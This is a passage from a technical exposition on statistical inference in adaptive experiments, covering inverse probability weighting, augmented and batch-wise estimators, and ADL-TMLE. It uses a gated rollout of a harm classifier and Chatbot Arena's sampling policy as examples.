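Lane (2019), in *Conditional Information and Inference in Response-Adaptive Allocation Designs*, makes the same distinction, writing that "only the likelihoods are the same". In many of Lane's simulations of 25 and 50 units, ordinary confidence intervals contained the true rates less often than they should.

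### Design information and outcome information

How a rollout unfolds is evidence about the effect, even though each allocation probability is known before the draw. In the running example, a new classifier that matches the old one is about five times as likely to pass the check as one that lets through a fifth more harm. Someone who hears only that the share rose to 50% therefore has evidence that the new classifier matches the old one.

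Marschner (2021), in *A General Framework for the Analysis of Adaptive Experiments*, calls this design information and separates it from outcome information. The likelihood is then the product of two parts:

L = Pr(realised design) × Pr(outcomes | realised design)

Both parts depend on the harm rates. This is consistent with the three products above, which condition each allocation probability on the outcomes before it. The first-period counts determine whether expansion happens, so an analyst with the full log learns nothing more from the expansion itself.

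The split matters when choosing which repetitions of the experiment to average over. Unconditional inference averages over all the ways the experiment could have gone, while conditional inference averages only over those with the same realised design. Marschner finds that conditional inference is inefficient because it discards the design information, but that unconditional inference may be biased for the design that occurred.

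In the three-user experiment with the 0.8 rule, arm A's estimate averages 0.575 when the arm gets two users and 0.35 when it gets one. These errors are in opposite directions, so they offset each other in the overall average, which has a smaller error than either case. In the running example with identical classifiers, the new classifier's measured harm rate is on average about 0.01 points too low if the share rises and about 0.055 points too high if it doesn't. The second error is about half a standard error, and the developer knows which of the two cases has occurred.

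Marschner suggests treating the two parts of the likelihood like two studies in a meta-analysis and checking whether they agree. Conditional bias is largest when they conflict, and a conditional analysis may then be more appropriate. In a rollout, they could conflict if the new classifier passed the first check and then did clearly worse in the second period.

Conditioning doesn't always make estimates less precise. Lane conditions on the number of units in each arm and chooses the success rates for which the expected averages, among experiments with those arm sizes, equal the observed ones. Lane compared the resulting intervals with unconditional intervals that also account for the adaptive design, across 90 combinations of allocation rule, sample size and success rates. The conditional intervals were at least as narrow in 66 of the 90 combinations, and the conditional estimates were less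 biased in all 90. But the calculations are demanding, and these experiments were far smaller than a rollout.

Chen and Andrews (2023) condition on the realised allocation probabilities in experiments run in batches. They prove that using only the last batch is optimal if nothing more is known about how the experiment adapts. For an expanding rollout, this would mean discarding the first period, which would raise the standard error of the difference from about 0.050 to 0.063 percentage points. A developer who knows that the gate responds only to the difference between the arms can use more of the data.

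### Whether the analyst may ignore the allocation

The case for ignoring the allocation rests on the likelihood principle, which holds that all the evidence in the data about an unknown quantity is in its likelihood. *Handling Covariates in the Design of Clinical Trials* (2011) notes that someone who follows the principle would disregard the randomisation procedure, whereas a randomisation test uses it directly. In such a test, the analyst assumes that the treatment makes no difference to anyone, keeps every outcome fixed and calculates how often the procedure would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed.

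The two approaches can give very different impressions of the same data. In the ECMO trial that Robertson and colleagues describe, all eleven babies on ECMO survived and the one baby on conventional treatment died. With uniform priors on the two survival rates, the posterior probability that ECMO is better is 98.9%, regardless of the rule used to assign babies to treatments.

The randomisation test here assumes that the urn started with one ball per treatment and gained one ball after each result, and that the baby who died was the second to arrive. If treatment made no difference, the urn would have given ECMO to all eleven survivors with probability 0.051, and independent coin flips would have done so with probability 0.0005. The urn makes this lopsided allocation more likely than coin flips do because each survival on ECMO raises the chance that the next baby gets ECMO.

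Each answer has a weakness. The randomisation test depends on assignments that never happened and on the choice to count ECMO survivors. The posterior depends heavily on the prior for conventional treatment, since only one baby received it. A developer may need both the posterior, to judge what the current rollout suggests, and frequentist error rates, to judge how often the release process would expand the rollout of a worse classifier if the company used it many times.

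*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) explains a more serious problem that Robins and Ritov found with ignoring the allocation. It can arise when the allocation probability depends on many continuous measurements of each conversation. Almost no two conversations then have similar measurements, so the analyst needs a model to predict how the new classifier would have handled the conversations that went to the old one. The model can be badly wrong if allocation and risk vary together in ways it smooths over.

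Robins and Ritov proved that no method that ignores the known allocation probabilities can guarantee a small error at a given sample size for every continuous outcome function and every allowed allocation rule. Inverse probability weighting can offer this guarantee, but maximum likelihood and Bayesian inference with independent priors can't, because they ignore the probabilities. Robins later proposed a compromise in which the Bayesian analyst sees only a summary of the data that incorporates the known probabilities. The problem doesn't arise in the running example, because every conversation in a period has the same allocation probability.

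Medical statistics has moved towards using both standards. In *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs*, Zhou and Ji (2021) propose a "calibrated Bayesian" approach, which uses posterior probabilities but also checks long-run error rates. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) describes a similar position in draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The guidance emphasises simulating a design's error rates and, where appropriate, calibrating its decision rules to a conventional false-positive rate. In some contexts the FDA may agree to a design without that calibration if the sponsor justifies it with Bayesian measures and thorough simulations.

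### A Bayesian framework from Airbnb

*Trustworthy Bayesian Inference in Batch-Adaptive Experimentation*, by Li, Wang and Dong, was published on Airbnb's website in January 2026 and presents a Bayesian method for experiments that update their allocation in batches. They write that such experiments lack tractable likelihoods and that the existing frequentist results are complex and hard to apply. The exact likelihood for single outcomes is simple, as the three products show. The likelihood is harder to work with on an online platform, which keeps observing the same users, so each cohort contributes new averages for as long as the experiment runs.

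Their method requires each new cohort's allocation to depend only on averages already observed, and each arm to keep a nonzero probability of assignment. It also assumes a form of sequential exchangeability. The central limit theorem then makes the cohort averages approximately normal, so the whole history can be written as a linear model. Each average covers everyone in the cohort and counts users in the other arm as zero, so its expected value is the allocation probability times the arm's mean. The allocation probabilities therefore remain in this approximate likelihood as known multipliers of the arm means.

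The basic version assumes that a user's outcomes in different periods are independent. This is doubtful for most products, since heavy users tend to remain heavy users, and wrongly assuming independence would make the results look more precise than they are. Li, Wang and Dong say that a more realistic covariance can replace this assumption.

The method uses a Bayes factor to decide whether the new version has an effect. This is the probability of the data if there is an effect, averaged over a prior for the effect's size, divided by the probability of the data if there is no effect. If both possibilities start out equally likely, a Bayes factor of 9 leaves a 10% probability of no effect. In simulations with Thompson sampling, a threshold of 9 kept the share of false discoveries below 10%.

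The share was well below 10%, and the published draft still contains a reviewer's margin comments asking why. Part of the reason is that the 10% limit applies to each discovery, and most discoveries are well below it. But Li also reports signs of miscalibration in replies to the comments and acknowledges that the likelihood model may be inaccurate. The simulations also drew the true effects from the same prior that the analysis used, whereas a real platform would have to estimate the prior from past experiments.

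### What a prior does to error rates

A prior centred on zero pulls the estimated effect towards zero. Suppose a developer's prior for the difference in harm rates has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. If the share of traffic rises to 50%, the standard error is about 0.05 points, and the posterior mean is about 80% of the measured difference. If the share stays at 5%, the standard error doubles, and the posterior mean is about half the measured difference. When the classifiers are identical, this shrinkage also halves the conditional bias in rollouts that fail the check. But if the new classifier is better or worse, the prior makes the estimated difference too small on average.

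The prior also affects the false-positive rate. The clearest evidence is about early stopping rather than adaptive allocation, but a gated rollout often involves both. Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026), in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, simulated tests that stop as soon as the new version has a 95% posterior probability of being better. With a flat prior and a check after every observation, this rule gave false positives in 30.3% of tests of identical versions. Repeatedly checking an ordinary significance test gave the same rate. Stopping at a Bayes factor of 20 instead kept the rate below 2%.

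In *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics*, Massonnaud, Manns and colleagues (2026) varied the prior in simulated trials of up to 500 observations. Under a weak prior, the false-positive rate rose from 5% with a single analysis to 17% with ten and 40% with 500. A sceptical prior, which gave more weight to effects close to zero, kept the rate between 1% and 4% but lowered the power of a single analysis from 80% to 61%.

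Massonnaud and colleagues also considered a reviewer who is more sceptical than the investigators. When the investigators used the weak prior, the reviewer could put the odds that a positive conclusion was correct at 19 to 1 with one analysis, but only 2.8 to 1 with 100. If the investigators shared the reviewer's sceptical prior, the odds were 47 to 1 with one analysis and 21 to 1 with 100. A release team and an outside safety reviewer could disagree in the same way about a rollout, even if they accepted the same likelihood.

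## Weighting each unit by the probability actually used

Inverse probability weighting (IPW) uses the allocation probabilities that likelihood methods usually leave out. It divides each outcome by the probability of the assignment that produced it. A conversation sent to the new classifier with a probability of 5% therefore counts as 20 conversations, and one sent with a probability of 50% counts as two.

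### Why the estimate is unbiased

Let g_i(a) be the probability that unit i gets arm a, given H_i, the recorded history when unit i arrives. The IPW estimate of arm a's mean outcome is

M(a) = (1/n) × Σ 1{A_i = a} Y_i / g_i(a)

where 1{A_i = a} is 1 if unit i gets arm a and 0 otherwise. The estimated effect is M(1) − M(0). Two lines show that M(a) is right on average:

E[1{A_i = a} Y_i / g_i(a) | H_i] = g_i(a) × Y_i(a) / g_i(a) = Y_i(a)

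E[M(a)] = (1/n) × Σ Y_i(a)

The first line holds for every possible history, however earlier outcomes influenced g_i(a), as long as g_i(a) is above zero. The second line averages over histories and units. In *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019) point out that the fixed divisor n is essential. An ordinary average divides by the number of units the arm received, and in an adaptive experiment that number depends on the outcomes.

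The experiment with three users and two identical arms shows the correction at work. Suppose a coin flip decides which of the first two users gets arm A, so each had a probability of 0.5 and the first outcome on arm A counts double. The weight on the third user depends on the 0.8 rule:

| First outcomes (A, B) | Chance that A gets the third user | Weight if it does | Expected ordinary average of A | Expected IPW estimate for A |
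|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.875 | 0.833 |
| 1, 0 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.800 | 0.833 |
| 0, 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.050 | 0.167 |
| 0, 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.125 | 0.167 |
| Mean | | | 0.4625 | 0.5 |

In every row, the chance of getting the third user times the weight is 1, so the allocation rule cancels out and the mean estimate is the true rate of 0.5. But individual estimates can be far from the true rate, and even above 1. If arm A fails first, then gets the third user despite a low chance of doing so and succeeds, its estimated success rate is 5/3. The mean squared error rises from 0.188 for the ordinary average to 0.226 for IPW, so in this tiny experiment the correction removes the bias but makes the estimate less accurate.

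### Fair bets and the normal approximation

To build a confidence interval, we also need the estimate's distribution. Let D_i be the error that unit i contributes, which is its weighted outcome minus Y_i(a). Given the past, D_i has mean zero. The running total of these errors is a martingale, like the winnings of a gambler who plays only fair games. The gambler can set each stake after seeing all the results so far, and the expected winnings are still zero. In an adaptive experiment, the allocation probability sets the stake. The errors are not independent, because early outcomes affect how large later errors can be, but they are uncorrelated, so the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances.

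The central limit theorem for martingales says that this sum is approximately normal under two conditions. No single error may dominate the total, and the total variance implied by the probabilities used must come out nearly the same in every repetition of the experiment. In symbols, with the potential outcomes held fixed, the variance of D_i given the past is Y_i(a)² × (1/g_i(a) − 1). If V_n is the sum of these variances, the result is

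Σ D_i / √E[V_n] → N(0, 1), provided that V_n / E[V_n] → 1 and no D_i dominates

The running example fails the condition on V_n. If both classifiers have a harm rate of 1%, V_n for the new classifier is about 20,000 when its share rises to 50% and 38,000 when it stays at 5%. Each happens about half the time, and larger periods would not bring the ratio of the two values closer to 1. The standard error of the new classifier's estimated harm rate is about 0.07 percentage points in the first case and 0.10 in the second, so the estimate's overall distribution is a mixture of two distributions with different spreads.

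Hadad and colleagues simulated a similar design with a million units and two identical arms. They split the first half of the units evenly, then gave the arm that was ahead a 90% chance of receiving each later unit. IPW removed the bias of the ordinary average, but its estimates were not quite normally distributed.

The condition on V_n holds if the allocation probabilities converge. Li and Zhao (2026) prove in *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* that it can also hold if the probabilities keep changing, as long as they depend only on a window of recent units whose share of the experiment shrinks toward zero as the experiment grows. For bounded outcomes, no single error dominates if the smallest allocation probability shrinks more slowly than 1/√n.

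Li and Zhao also simulated what happens near and beyond that limit. Their experiment had 200 units, the first 50 split evenly. After that, the arm that was behind received unit t with a probability that shrank at one of four speeds:

| Probability for the arm that is behind | Its value at unit 200 | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average interval length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t^0.3 | 20% | 94.9% | 96 |
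| 1/t^0.5 | 7% | 94.5% | 127 |
| 1/t^0.7 | 2.5% | 88.6% | 186 |
| 1/t^0.9 | 0.8% | 75.4% | 263 |

The true effect was about 100. Coverage fell even though the intervals got longer, because a few rare units had very large weights. A run that happens to contain none of these units gives a poor estimate and a standard error that is too small.

### Adding a prediction

Augmented IPW (AIPW) uses the weights only on the part of the outcome that a prediction misses. If m_i(a) is the predicted outcome of unit i under arm a, the unit contributes

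m_i(a) + 1{A_i = a} × (Y_i − m_i(a)) / g_i(a)

As long as the prediction is fixed before the draw, the second term has mean Y_i(a) − m_i(a) given the past, so the total has mean Y_i(a) even if the prediction is bad. A good prediction lowers the variance because the weights multiply smaller residuals. In simulations of an adaptive design by Wei, *Design Stability in Adaptive Experiments* (2025) found that AIPW intervals had reliable coverage and were substantially shorter than IPW intervals.

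How much AIPW reduces variance depends on the outcome. Suppose 60% of users return the next day and each arm gets half the traffic. Predicting 0.6 for everyone reduces the variance of an arm's estimate by 43%. For a harm rate of 1%, predicting 0.01 for everyone reduces it by only 0.5%. Even if the developer can identify a high-risk fifth of conversations, with a harm rate of 4% compared with 0.25% in the rest, using those rates as predictions reduces the variance by less than 2%. AIPW will therefore help little with rare harms unless the developer can predict quite precisely which conversations will go wrong.

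The prediction for a unit must not use that unit's own outcome. A flexible model fitted to data that include Y_i can reproduce part of its noise, which makes the residuals too small and the interval too narrow. Li and Zhao show this in a simulation with 2,000 units, one measured characteristic and assignment by coin flip. When they fitted a random forest, a flexible machine-learning model, to all the units, nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect only 68.7% of the time. When they predicted each unit from earlier units only, coverage was 96.5%. The point estimates were about equally accurate, but the intervals were less than half as long when the forest was fitted to all the units. In the same simulation, a linear regression fitted to all the units had 94.6% coverage.

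Cross-fitting is the usual alternative. The analyst splits the units into groups and predicts each group's outcomes with a model fitted to the other groups. This works in a fixed experiment, where the other groups contain no information about a unit's own draw or noise. In an adaptive experiment, later assignments may depend on the unit's outcome, so a model fitted to later units can contain information about that outcome. The analyst has to prevent this, most simply by using only past units or batches for each prediction.

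### Weights that keep the variance steady

Hadad and colleagues keep the AIPW contributions but no longer average them equally. They multiply each by a further weight h_i(a), which depends only on the past, and divide the total by the sum of these weights. In the simplest version,

h_i(a) = √(g_i(a)/n)

This makes h_i(a)²/g_i(a) equal to 1/n for every unit. Each unit then adds roughly the same amount to the variance whatever its allocation probability, so the condition on total variance holds by construction. An outcome's overall weight is proportional to 1/√g_i(a) instead of 1/g_i(a). In the running example, a harmful conversation in the new arm's first period counts about three times as much as one in the second period, after an expansion, compared with ten times as much under plain IPW.

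The weights make the estimate slightly biased in finite samples, because their sum is random, but the bias disappears as the experiment grows. The allocation probabilities don't have to converge, and may even shrink towards zero, as long as they shrink more slowly than 1/t. An algorithm that minimises losses to users as fast as possible would reduce a bad arm's probability too quickly to meet this condition.

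A second version, the "two-point" scheme, also accounts for future changes in the allocation. It averages two scenarios, one in which the arm stays in favour and one in which its probability falls as fast as the experiment's rules allow. The current allocation probability determines how much each scenario counts. The scheme therefore reduces the influence of unlikely assignments with very large inverse weights.

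To compare these methods, Hadad and colleagues simulated three arms under a modified Thompson sampling rule, which kept each arm's probability above a slowly falling floor. The experiments ran to 100,000 units, with 100,000 repetitions. When the arms were equal or nearly so, confidence intervals based on ordinary averages missed the true value far too often. Plain AIPW was unbiased but gave wide intervals, and its test statistic was far from normally distributed when the arms were equal. Both weighting schemes had "roughly correct" coverage, and the two-point scheme gave the tighter intervals. This held even when one arm was so inferior that it received only about 50 of the 100,000 units. The ordinary average often had the smaller mean squared error, especially when the arms differed a lot, so a developer who wants only a point estimate may do better without the weights.

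### Estimates batch by batch

A gated rollout or a batched bandit holds the allocation probability constant within each period. Batched least squares, which Zhang and colleagues propose, uses this by treating each batch as a small randomised experiment of its own. The analyst computes the difference between the arms within each batch, subtracts the hypothesised effect and divides by the standard error to get a z-score. With T batches, the combined test statistic is

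Z = (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_T) / √T

Earlier results determine the allocation for each batch and so affect the precision of its estimated difference between arms. Given those results, however, the batch's z-score is approximately standard normal whatever the allocation is. The combined statistic is therefore approximately normal even if the arms are equal and the allocation never settles. The theorem applies to a fixed number of batches as their size grows, so each batch must be large enough to give both arms a reasonable sample. Because the method compares only units from the same batch, it also remains valid when the baseline changes between batches, provided the effect is constant.

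Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 100,000 simulated experiments, with batches of 25 units and allocation probabilities between 10% and 90%. With fewer than about 300 units in total, it controlled false positives more reliably than Hadad and colleagues' adaptive weights. From about 500 units, both methods controlled them reliably, and the adaptive weights had slightly more power if nothing drifted.

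This version assumes that outcomes vary equally in both arms, which is false for yes/no outcomes whenever the arms have different rates (unless the rates add up to 1). Kemper and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Inference for Batched Adaptive Experiments*, remove the assumption. They compute the variance of each batch's difference as

v_t = σ²_1,t / N_1,t + σ²_0,t / N_0,t

and weight the difference by 1/√v_t. The standard error of the combined estimate is √T divided by the sum of these weights.

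The simulations used 25 batches of 500 units, again with 100,000 repetitions. In one test, the arms had equal means but standard deviations of 4 and 1, and most units went to whichever arm was ahead. The equal-variance method gave false positives 17% of the time, while the new version gave the intended 5%. The error was much smaller under Thompson sampling with success rates of 70% and 40%, where the equal-variance method rejected a true hypothesis about 6% of the time. A developer comparing harm rates of 1% and 0.8% would have a smaller difference in variance than in the first test, but the correction has almost no downside.

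In the counts used earlier for the running example's likelihood, the new classifier's harm rate was 0.8% in both periods and the old one's was 1%. All four methods in the table below therefore estimate a fall of 0.20 percentage points, but their precision differs:

| Method | First period's weight in the new classifier's rate | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averages | 9% | 0.046 points |
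| IPW | 50% | 0.072 points |
| Weights proportional to √g_i(a) | 24% | 0.050 points |
| Batch by batch | 31% | 0.058 points |

IPW gives the first period half the weight because half of all conversations arrived then, although the new classifier let harm through only 40 times in that period. The other two corrections recover much of the lost precision. The ordinary averages look best partly because they compare the new classifier's second-period conversations with the old one's first-period conversations, which is valid only if nothing else changed between the periods. Another option is to divide by the average allocation instead of each unit's own probability.

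### Inference without a larger population

Hadad and colleagues assume that units are independent draws from one unchanging population. Live traffic rarely meets this assumption. Weekend users may differ from weekday users, and a new jailbreak can appear halfway through a rollout.

Li and Zhao drop the assumption. They treat the units in the experiment and their potential outcomes as fixed, so the random assignment is the only source of chance. This approach is called design-based inference, and the two-line proof above already uses it. The IPW and AIPW estimates remain unbiased for the average treatment effect among these units, no matter how the mix of users changes over time. The intervals are valid in large samples if the variance and size conditions hold.

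The usual variance estimate is too large on average unless the treatment has the same effect on every unit. We never observe both potential outcomes for a unit, so the data can't fully separate variation in the effect from chance. The intervals therefore tend to contain the true effect more often than their stated confidence level. Li and Zhao narrow them by using the outcome predictions to account for part of the variation. In the simulation with 2,000 units, this reduced the average interval length from 0.254 to 0.185 with linear regression, and coverage fell from 99.6% to 94.5%.

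Under the same framework, Hadad and colleagues' variance-stabilising weights can give biased estimates when outcomes change over time. Li and Zhao simulated 200 units whose outcomes rose over time in both arms, but faster in the better arm. The first 50 units were split evenly, and each later unit had an 80% chance of going to the leading arm. The true effect was about 100. The variance-stabilising weights overestimated it by 17 on average, while IPW was off by less than 1. The weights emphasised late units in the better arm and early units in the worse one, so the estimate combined the difference between arms with the change over time. A developer who expects traffic to change may therefore prefer plain AIPW or batch-by-batch estimates, despite their wider intervals.

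Design-based inference estimates effects only for the units in the experiment. In the running example, a valid interval describes the effect on those 200,000 conversations, and applying it to next month's traffic requires a separate argument.

### Chatbot Arena

The best-documented adaptive comparison of AI models comes from a public website, Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), rather than a developer's rollout. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the statistical methods behind the site, using about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models. Each arm is a pair of models, and the outcome is the vote.

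The platform already showed evenly matched models together more often, because their order was the most uncertain. Chiang and colleagues also give an adaptive rule, which makes the probability of a pair proportional to how much one more vote would shrink its confidence interval:

P_t(a) ∝ √(σ_a²/n_a) − √(σ_a²/(n_a + 1))

Here n_a is the number of votes on pair a so far, and σ_a² is a variance estimated from the votes. If two pairs have the same estimated variance, one with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to appear next as one with 400. Like Neyman allocation, the rule is designed to improve precision, not to give visitors the better model.

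To estimate how often one model beats another, Chiang and colleagues use IPW, dividing each vote by the probability of showing that pair at that time. Their normal approximation requires these probabilities to stay above a positive minimum and to converge. The ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a score s and sets the chance that model 1 beats model 2 to 1/(1 + e^(s_2 − s_1)). They fit the scores by maximum likelihood, weighting each vote by one over its pair's probability so that the ranking reflects an even mix of all pairs. The mix would not affect the scores being estimated if the Bradley-Terry formula were exactly right, but if it is only an approximation, an unweighted fit would depend on which pairs the platform chose to show. However, the formula for the scores uses a single probability per pair, while the formula for win rates uses the probability at each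 moment.

By 2026 the sampling policy looked different. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026) describes the probabilities of public models as "typically uniform", with adjustments such as sampling new or leading models more often. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the adjustments but drops the examples. Sampling leading models more often makes the allocation adaptive, because models become leaders by winning votes. Neither version gives a formula for the adjustments. The adjustments have been controversial. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Arena sampled proprietary models more often than open ones and removed them less often. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve users' experience.

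Reweighting keeps the scores unbiased only if the weights match the probabilities the platform used, and no weight can recover a pair that never appears. The claim in both versions of the policy that the scores stay unbiased "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set" is therefore too strong as a general statement. Every battle includes at least one public model, so two unreleased models never meet, and the Bradley-Terry formula can compare them only through shared opponents. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that the platform has changed its sampling weights as models came and went. These changes also put the normal approximation in question, which affects the published rankings because Arena derives each model's range of plausible ranks from the confidence intervals.

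Weighting by probability also doesn't correct biases in how people vote. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its one-to-one chats into battles between two randomly sampled models, and in May it began counting the votes from these battles. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters favoured the model on the left, and that models did better if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry fit.

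Outsiders can check only part of this. Arena has released a package with the code that it says runs all its leaderboards. But the short example in that package, LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, loads only three columns: the two models and the winner. An analyst with those columns could count how often each pair appeared overall, but could not recover the probability in use at the time of each vote.

### What to log

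A developer who wants to use any of these weights should log the probability that the system actually used in each unit's random draw, because the planned ramp percentage may differ from it. Suppose the dashboard in the running example shows 50% for the whole second period, but slow servers keep applying 5% to the first 20,000 conversations. An analyst who uses 50% throughout gives too little weight to the new classifier's conversations and too much to the old one's. If both classifiers have a true harm rate of 1%, IPW then estimates about 0.91% for the new one and 1.09% for the old one. This false improvement of 0.18 percentage points is more than twice its standard error.

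A check on the weights would catch the mistake. If the probabilities are right, the sum of 1/g_i(a) over the units that received arm a should be close to the total number of units. Here the sum for the new classifier is about 182,000 instead of 200,000, while chance alone would move it by only about 1,400.

When a developer widens a hash range from 5% to 50%, returning users already in the new arm stay there with probability 1, and each of the others moves into it with probability 45/95, or about 47%, so the 50% on the dashboard is wrong for both groups. The simplest solution is to treat the user as the unit, randomise each user once and record the probability used at that time.

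The log should also record the time of the draw, the arm, the version of the allocation rule and any characteristics the rule used. With Thompson sampling, the system should calculate and save the probability before the draw, because the distributions it depends on change with the next update. Inverse weighting doesn't work with an upper confidence bound rule, which makes no random draw.

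## Estimating with the average allocation

In the running example, plain IPW gives the first 5,000 conversations on the new classifier as much influence as the next 50,000, which makes the estimate imprecise. In 2025, Zhang and van der Laan proposed an estimator that divides by the average allocation instead of each unit's own probability. They call it adaptive-design-likelihood-based targeted maximum likelihood estimation (ADL-TMLE). Like any TMLE, it adjusts a fitted outcome model to estimate one chosen effect.

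### One probability for the whole experiment

For arm a and characteristics w, the average allocation is

ḡ(a | w) = (1/n) × Σ g_i(a | w)

The sum runs over all n units, including those whose characteristics are not w. For each unit, the analyst calculates the probability for a unit with characteristics w under the allocation rule in force when that unit arrived. A developer that used ten versions of a rule therefore needs ten probabilities for each kind of conversation and the number of conversations that arrived under each version. In the running example, the average for the new classifier after an expansion is (0.05 + 0.5)/2 = 0.275.

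Zhang and van der Laan point out that this makes the analysis possible when operational or privacy constraints prevent an organisation from reporting every individual probability. An outside auditor could do the analysis with the arms, characteristics, outcomes and a short table of averages.

The disadvantage is that nobody knows the average until the experiment ends. In an adaptive experiment it depends on the outcomes, so the two-line proof that IPW is unbiased no longer applies. In the experiment with three users and two identical arms, the expected IPW estimate of arm A's success rate is 0.465 with the average allocation, close to the ordinary average's 0.4625 and below the true rate of 0.5. Compared with IPW using each unit's own probability, this estimator adds some bias but has lower variance, and its mean squared error is 0.194 instead of 0.226. If the average allocation settles to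 a fixed value, the bias of ADL-TMLE becomes negligible relative to its standard error as the experiment grows.

### The steps of the estimator

Consider again the developer with 100,000 conversations, of which 20,000 come from high-risk accounts, and a new classifier that halves the harm rate in both groups. This time the rollout is adaptive. In the first half, the new classifier gets 70% of the high-risk conversations and 5% of the others. The results look good, so in the second half it gets 90% and 15%. Its average allocation is 80% for high-risk conversations and 10% for the rest. If every count equals its expected value, the data are:

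| Group and arm | Conversations | Harmful | Weighting covariate | First prediction | Updated prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk, new | 16,000 | 320 | 1.25 | 1.375% | 1.00% |
| High-risk, old | 4,000 | 160 | −5 | 0.447% | 1.58% |
| Other, new | 8,000 | 10 | 10 | 1.375% | 0.11% |
| Other, old | 72,000 | 180 | −1.11 | 0.447% | 0.59% |

The analyst first fits an outcome model m(a, w), which predicts the harm rate for each arm and each kind of conversation. The model can be anything from a simple regression to a machine-learning method. The table uses a deliberately bad model that ignores the risk group and predicts each arm's overall harm rate for every conversation, so it makes the new classifier look 0.93 percentage points worse.

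The analyst then computes the average allocation and uses it to form the weighting covariate:

H(1, w) = 1/ḡ(1 | w) and H(0, w) = −1/ḡ(0 | w)

The update adds a multiple of this covariate to the first prediction on the logit scale, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)):

logit m*(a, w) = logit m(a, w) + ε × H(a, w)

The only unknown is ε. The analyst finds it by maximum likelihood, which here means a logistic regression with one coefficient and the first prediction held fixed. The logit scale keeps every prediction between 0 and 1. For an outcome on another scale, Zhang and van der Laan (2026), in *Longitudinal Adaptive Experimental Design for Learning Multiple Target Estimands*, rescale the data to that range and convert the estimate back afterwards. At the solution, the weighted prediction errors add up to zero:

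Σ H(A_i, W_i) × [Y_i − m*(A_i, W_i)] = 0

In the table, this gives ε ≈ −0.254. The estimated effect is the average difference between the two updated predictions, taken over all units whichever arm they received:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ [m*(1, W_i) − m*(0, W_i)]

The average prediction is 0.29% for the new classifier and 0.79% for the old one, so the estimated effect is a fall of 0.50 percentage points, equal to the true effect.

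The updated model still describes the data poorly. It predicts 1.58% harm for high-risk conversations under the old classifier, when the true rate is 4%. Its average for each arm is also about 0.21 percentage points too low. These two errors cancel in the difference between the arms, and a single ε can correct only that difference. A developer who also wants each arm's harm rate needs a separate update for each arm.

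For the confidence interval, the analyst computes one value per unit:

D_i = m*(1, W_i) − m*(0, W_i) − estimate + H(A_i, W_i) × [Y_i − m*(A_i, W_i)]

The standard error is the standard deviation of these values divided by √n, and the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here the standard error is 0.075 points and the interval runs from −0.65 to −0.35. A perfect outcome model would hardly narrow the interval, because even someone who knows the true harm rates can't predict which few conversations will go wrong.

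### How errors in the outcome model cancel

TMLE is doubly robust, meaning it converges to the true effect if either the outcome model or the allocation probability is correct. *An Online Meta-Level Adaptive Design Framework with Targeted Learning Inference* (2024) notes that an adaptive experimenter knows the allocation probability, so the estimate remains consistent even if the outcome model is wrong. A better outcome model can still reduce the variance.

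With the average allocation, this protection works across the whole experiment and not unit by unit. Suppose the model's prediction for some arm and kind of unit is too low by an amount b. In expectation, unit i contributes a correction of b × g_i/ḡ. For the new classifier in the running example, this is 0.18b in the first period, which is too small, and 1.82b in the second, which is too large. The average is right:

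(1/n) × Σ [g_i(a | w)/ḡ(a | w)] × b = b

The errors cancel only if b is the same throughout. ADL-TMLE therefore assumes that the distribution of outcomes for a given arm and given characteristics stays the same during the experiment, and that the mix of characteristics does too. IPW and AIPW with each unit's own probability don't need either assumption, because they make the full correction for every unit. Part of ADL-TMLE's extra precision therefore depends on assumptions that may not hold for live traffic.

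Double robustness also helps when the logged probabilities are wrong. In the earlier example of slow servers, IPW used the 50% allocation shown on the dashboard and gave a false improvement of 0.18 points between identical classifiers. Even with the wrong allocation, ADL-TMLE would estimate a difference of zero on average if its outcome model correctly predicted a 1% harm rate in both arms.

### Jensen's inequality and the gain in precision

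Van der Laan published the predecessor of ADL-TMLE in 2008. It follows the same steps, but its weighting covariate uses each unit's own assignment probability instead of the average. It also requires each of those probabilities to stay above a positive minimum. ADL-TMLE requires this only of the average, so it can be used even if one arm gets no traffic for some periods.

Suppose both versions use the same outcome model and it is correct. If outcomes in one arm have variance σ², that arm adds σ²/n times a factor to the variance of the estimated effect. The factor is the mean of 1/g_i in the 2008 version and 1/ḡ in ADL-TMLE. Jensen's inequality says that for a curve that bends upwards, the mean of the curve's values is at least as large as its value at the mean. The curve 1/g bends upwards, so

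(1/n) × Σ 1/g_i ≥ 1/ḡ

The two sides are equal only if every unit has the same probability, as in a fixed A/B test. *Design Stability in Adaptive Experiments* finds that the variances of IPW and AIPW also depend on the mean of the inverse probabilities, so these estimators have the same extra variance as the 2008 version.

In the running example, the inverse probabilities for the new classifier are 20 in the first period and 2 in the second, with a mean of 11. The inverse of the mean probability is 1/0.275, or about 3.6. With the counts used before, a harm rate of 0.8% for the new classifier and 1% for the old one, the two versions compare as follows:

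| Version | Factor, new arm | Factor, old arm | Standard error | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit's own probability | 11 | 1.53 | 0.072 points | −0.34 to −0.06 |
| Average allocation | 3.64 | 1.38 | 0.046 points | −0.29 to −0.11 |

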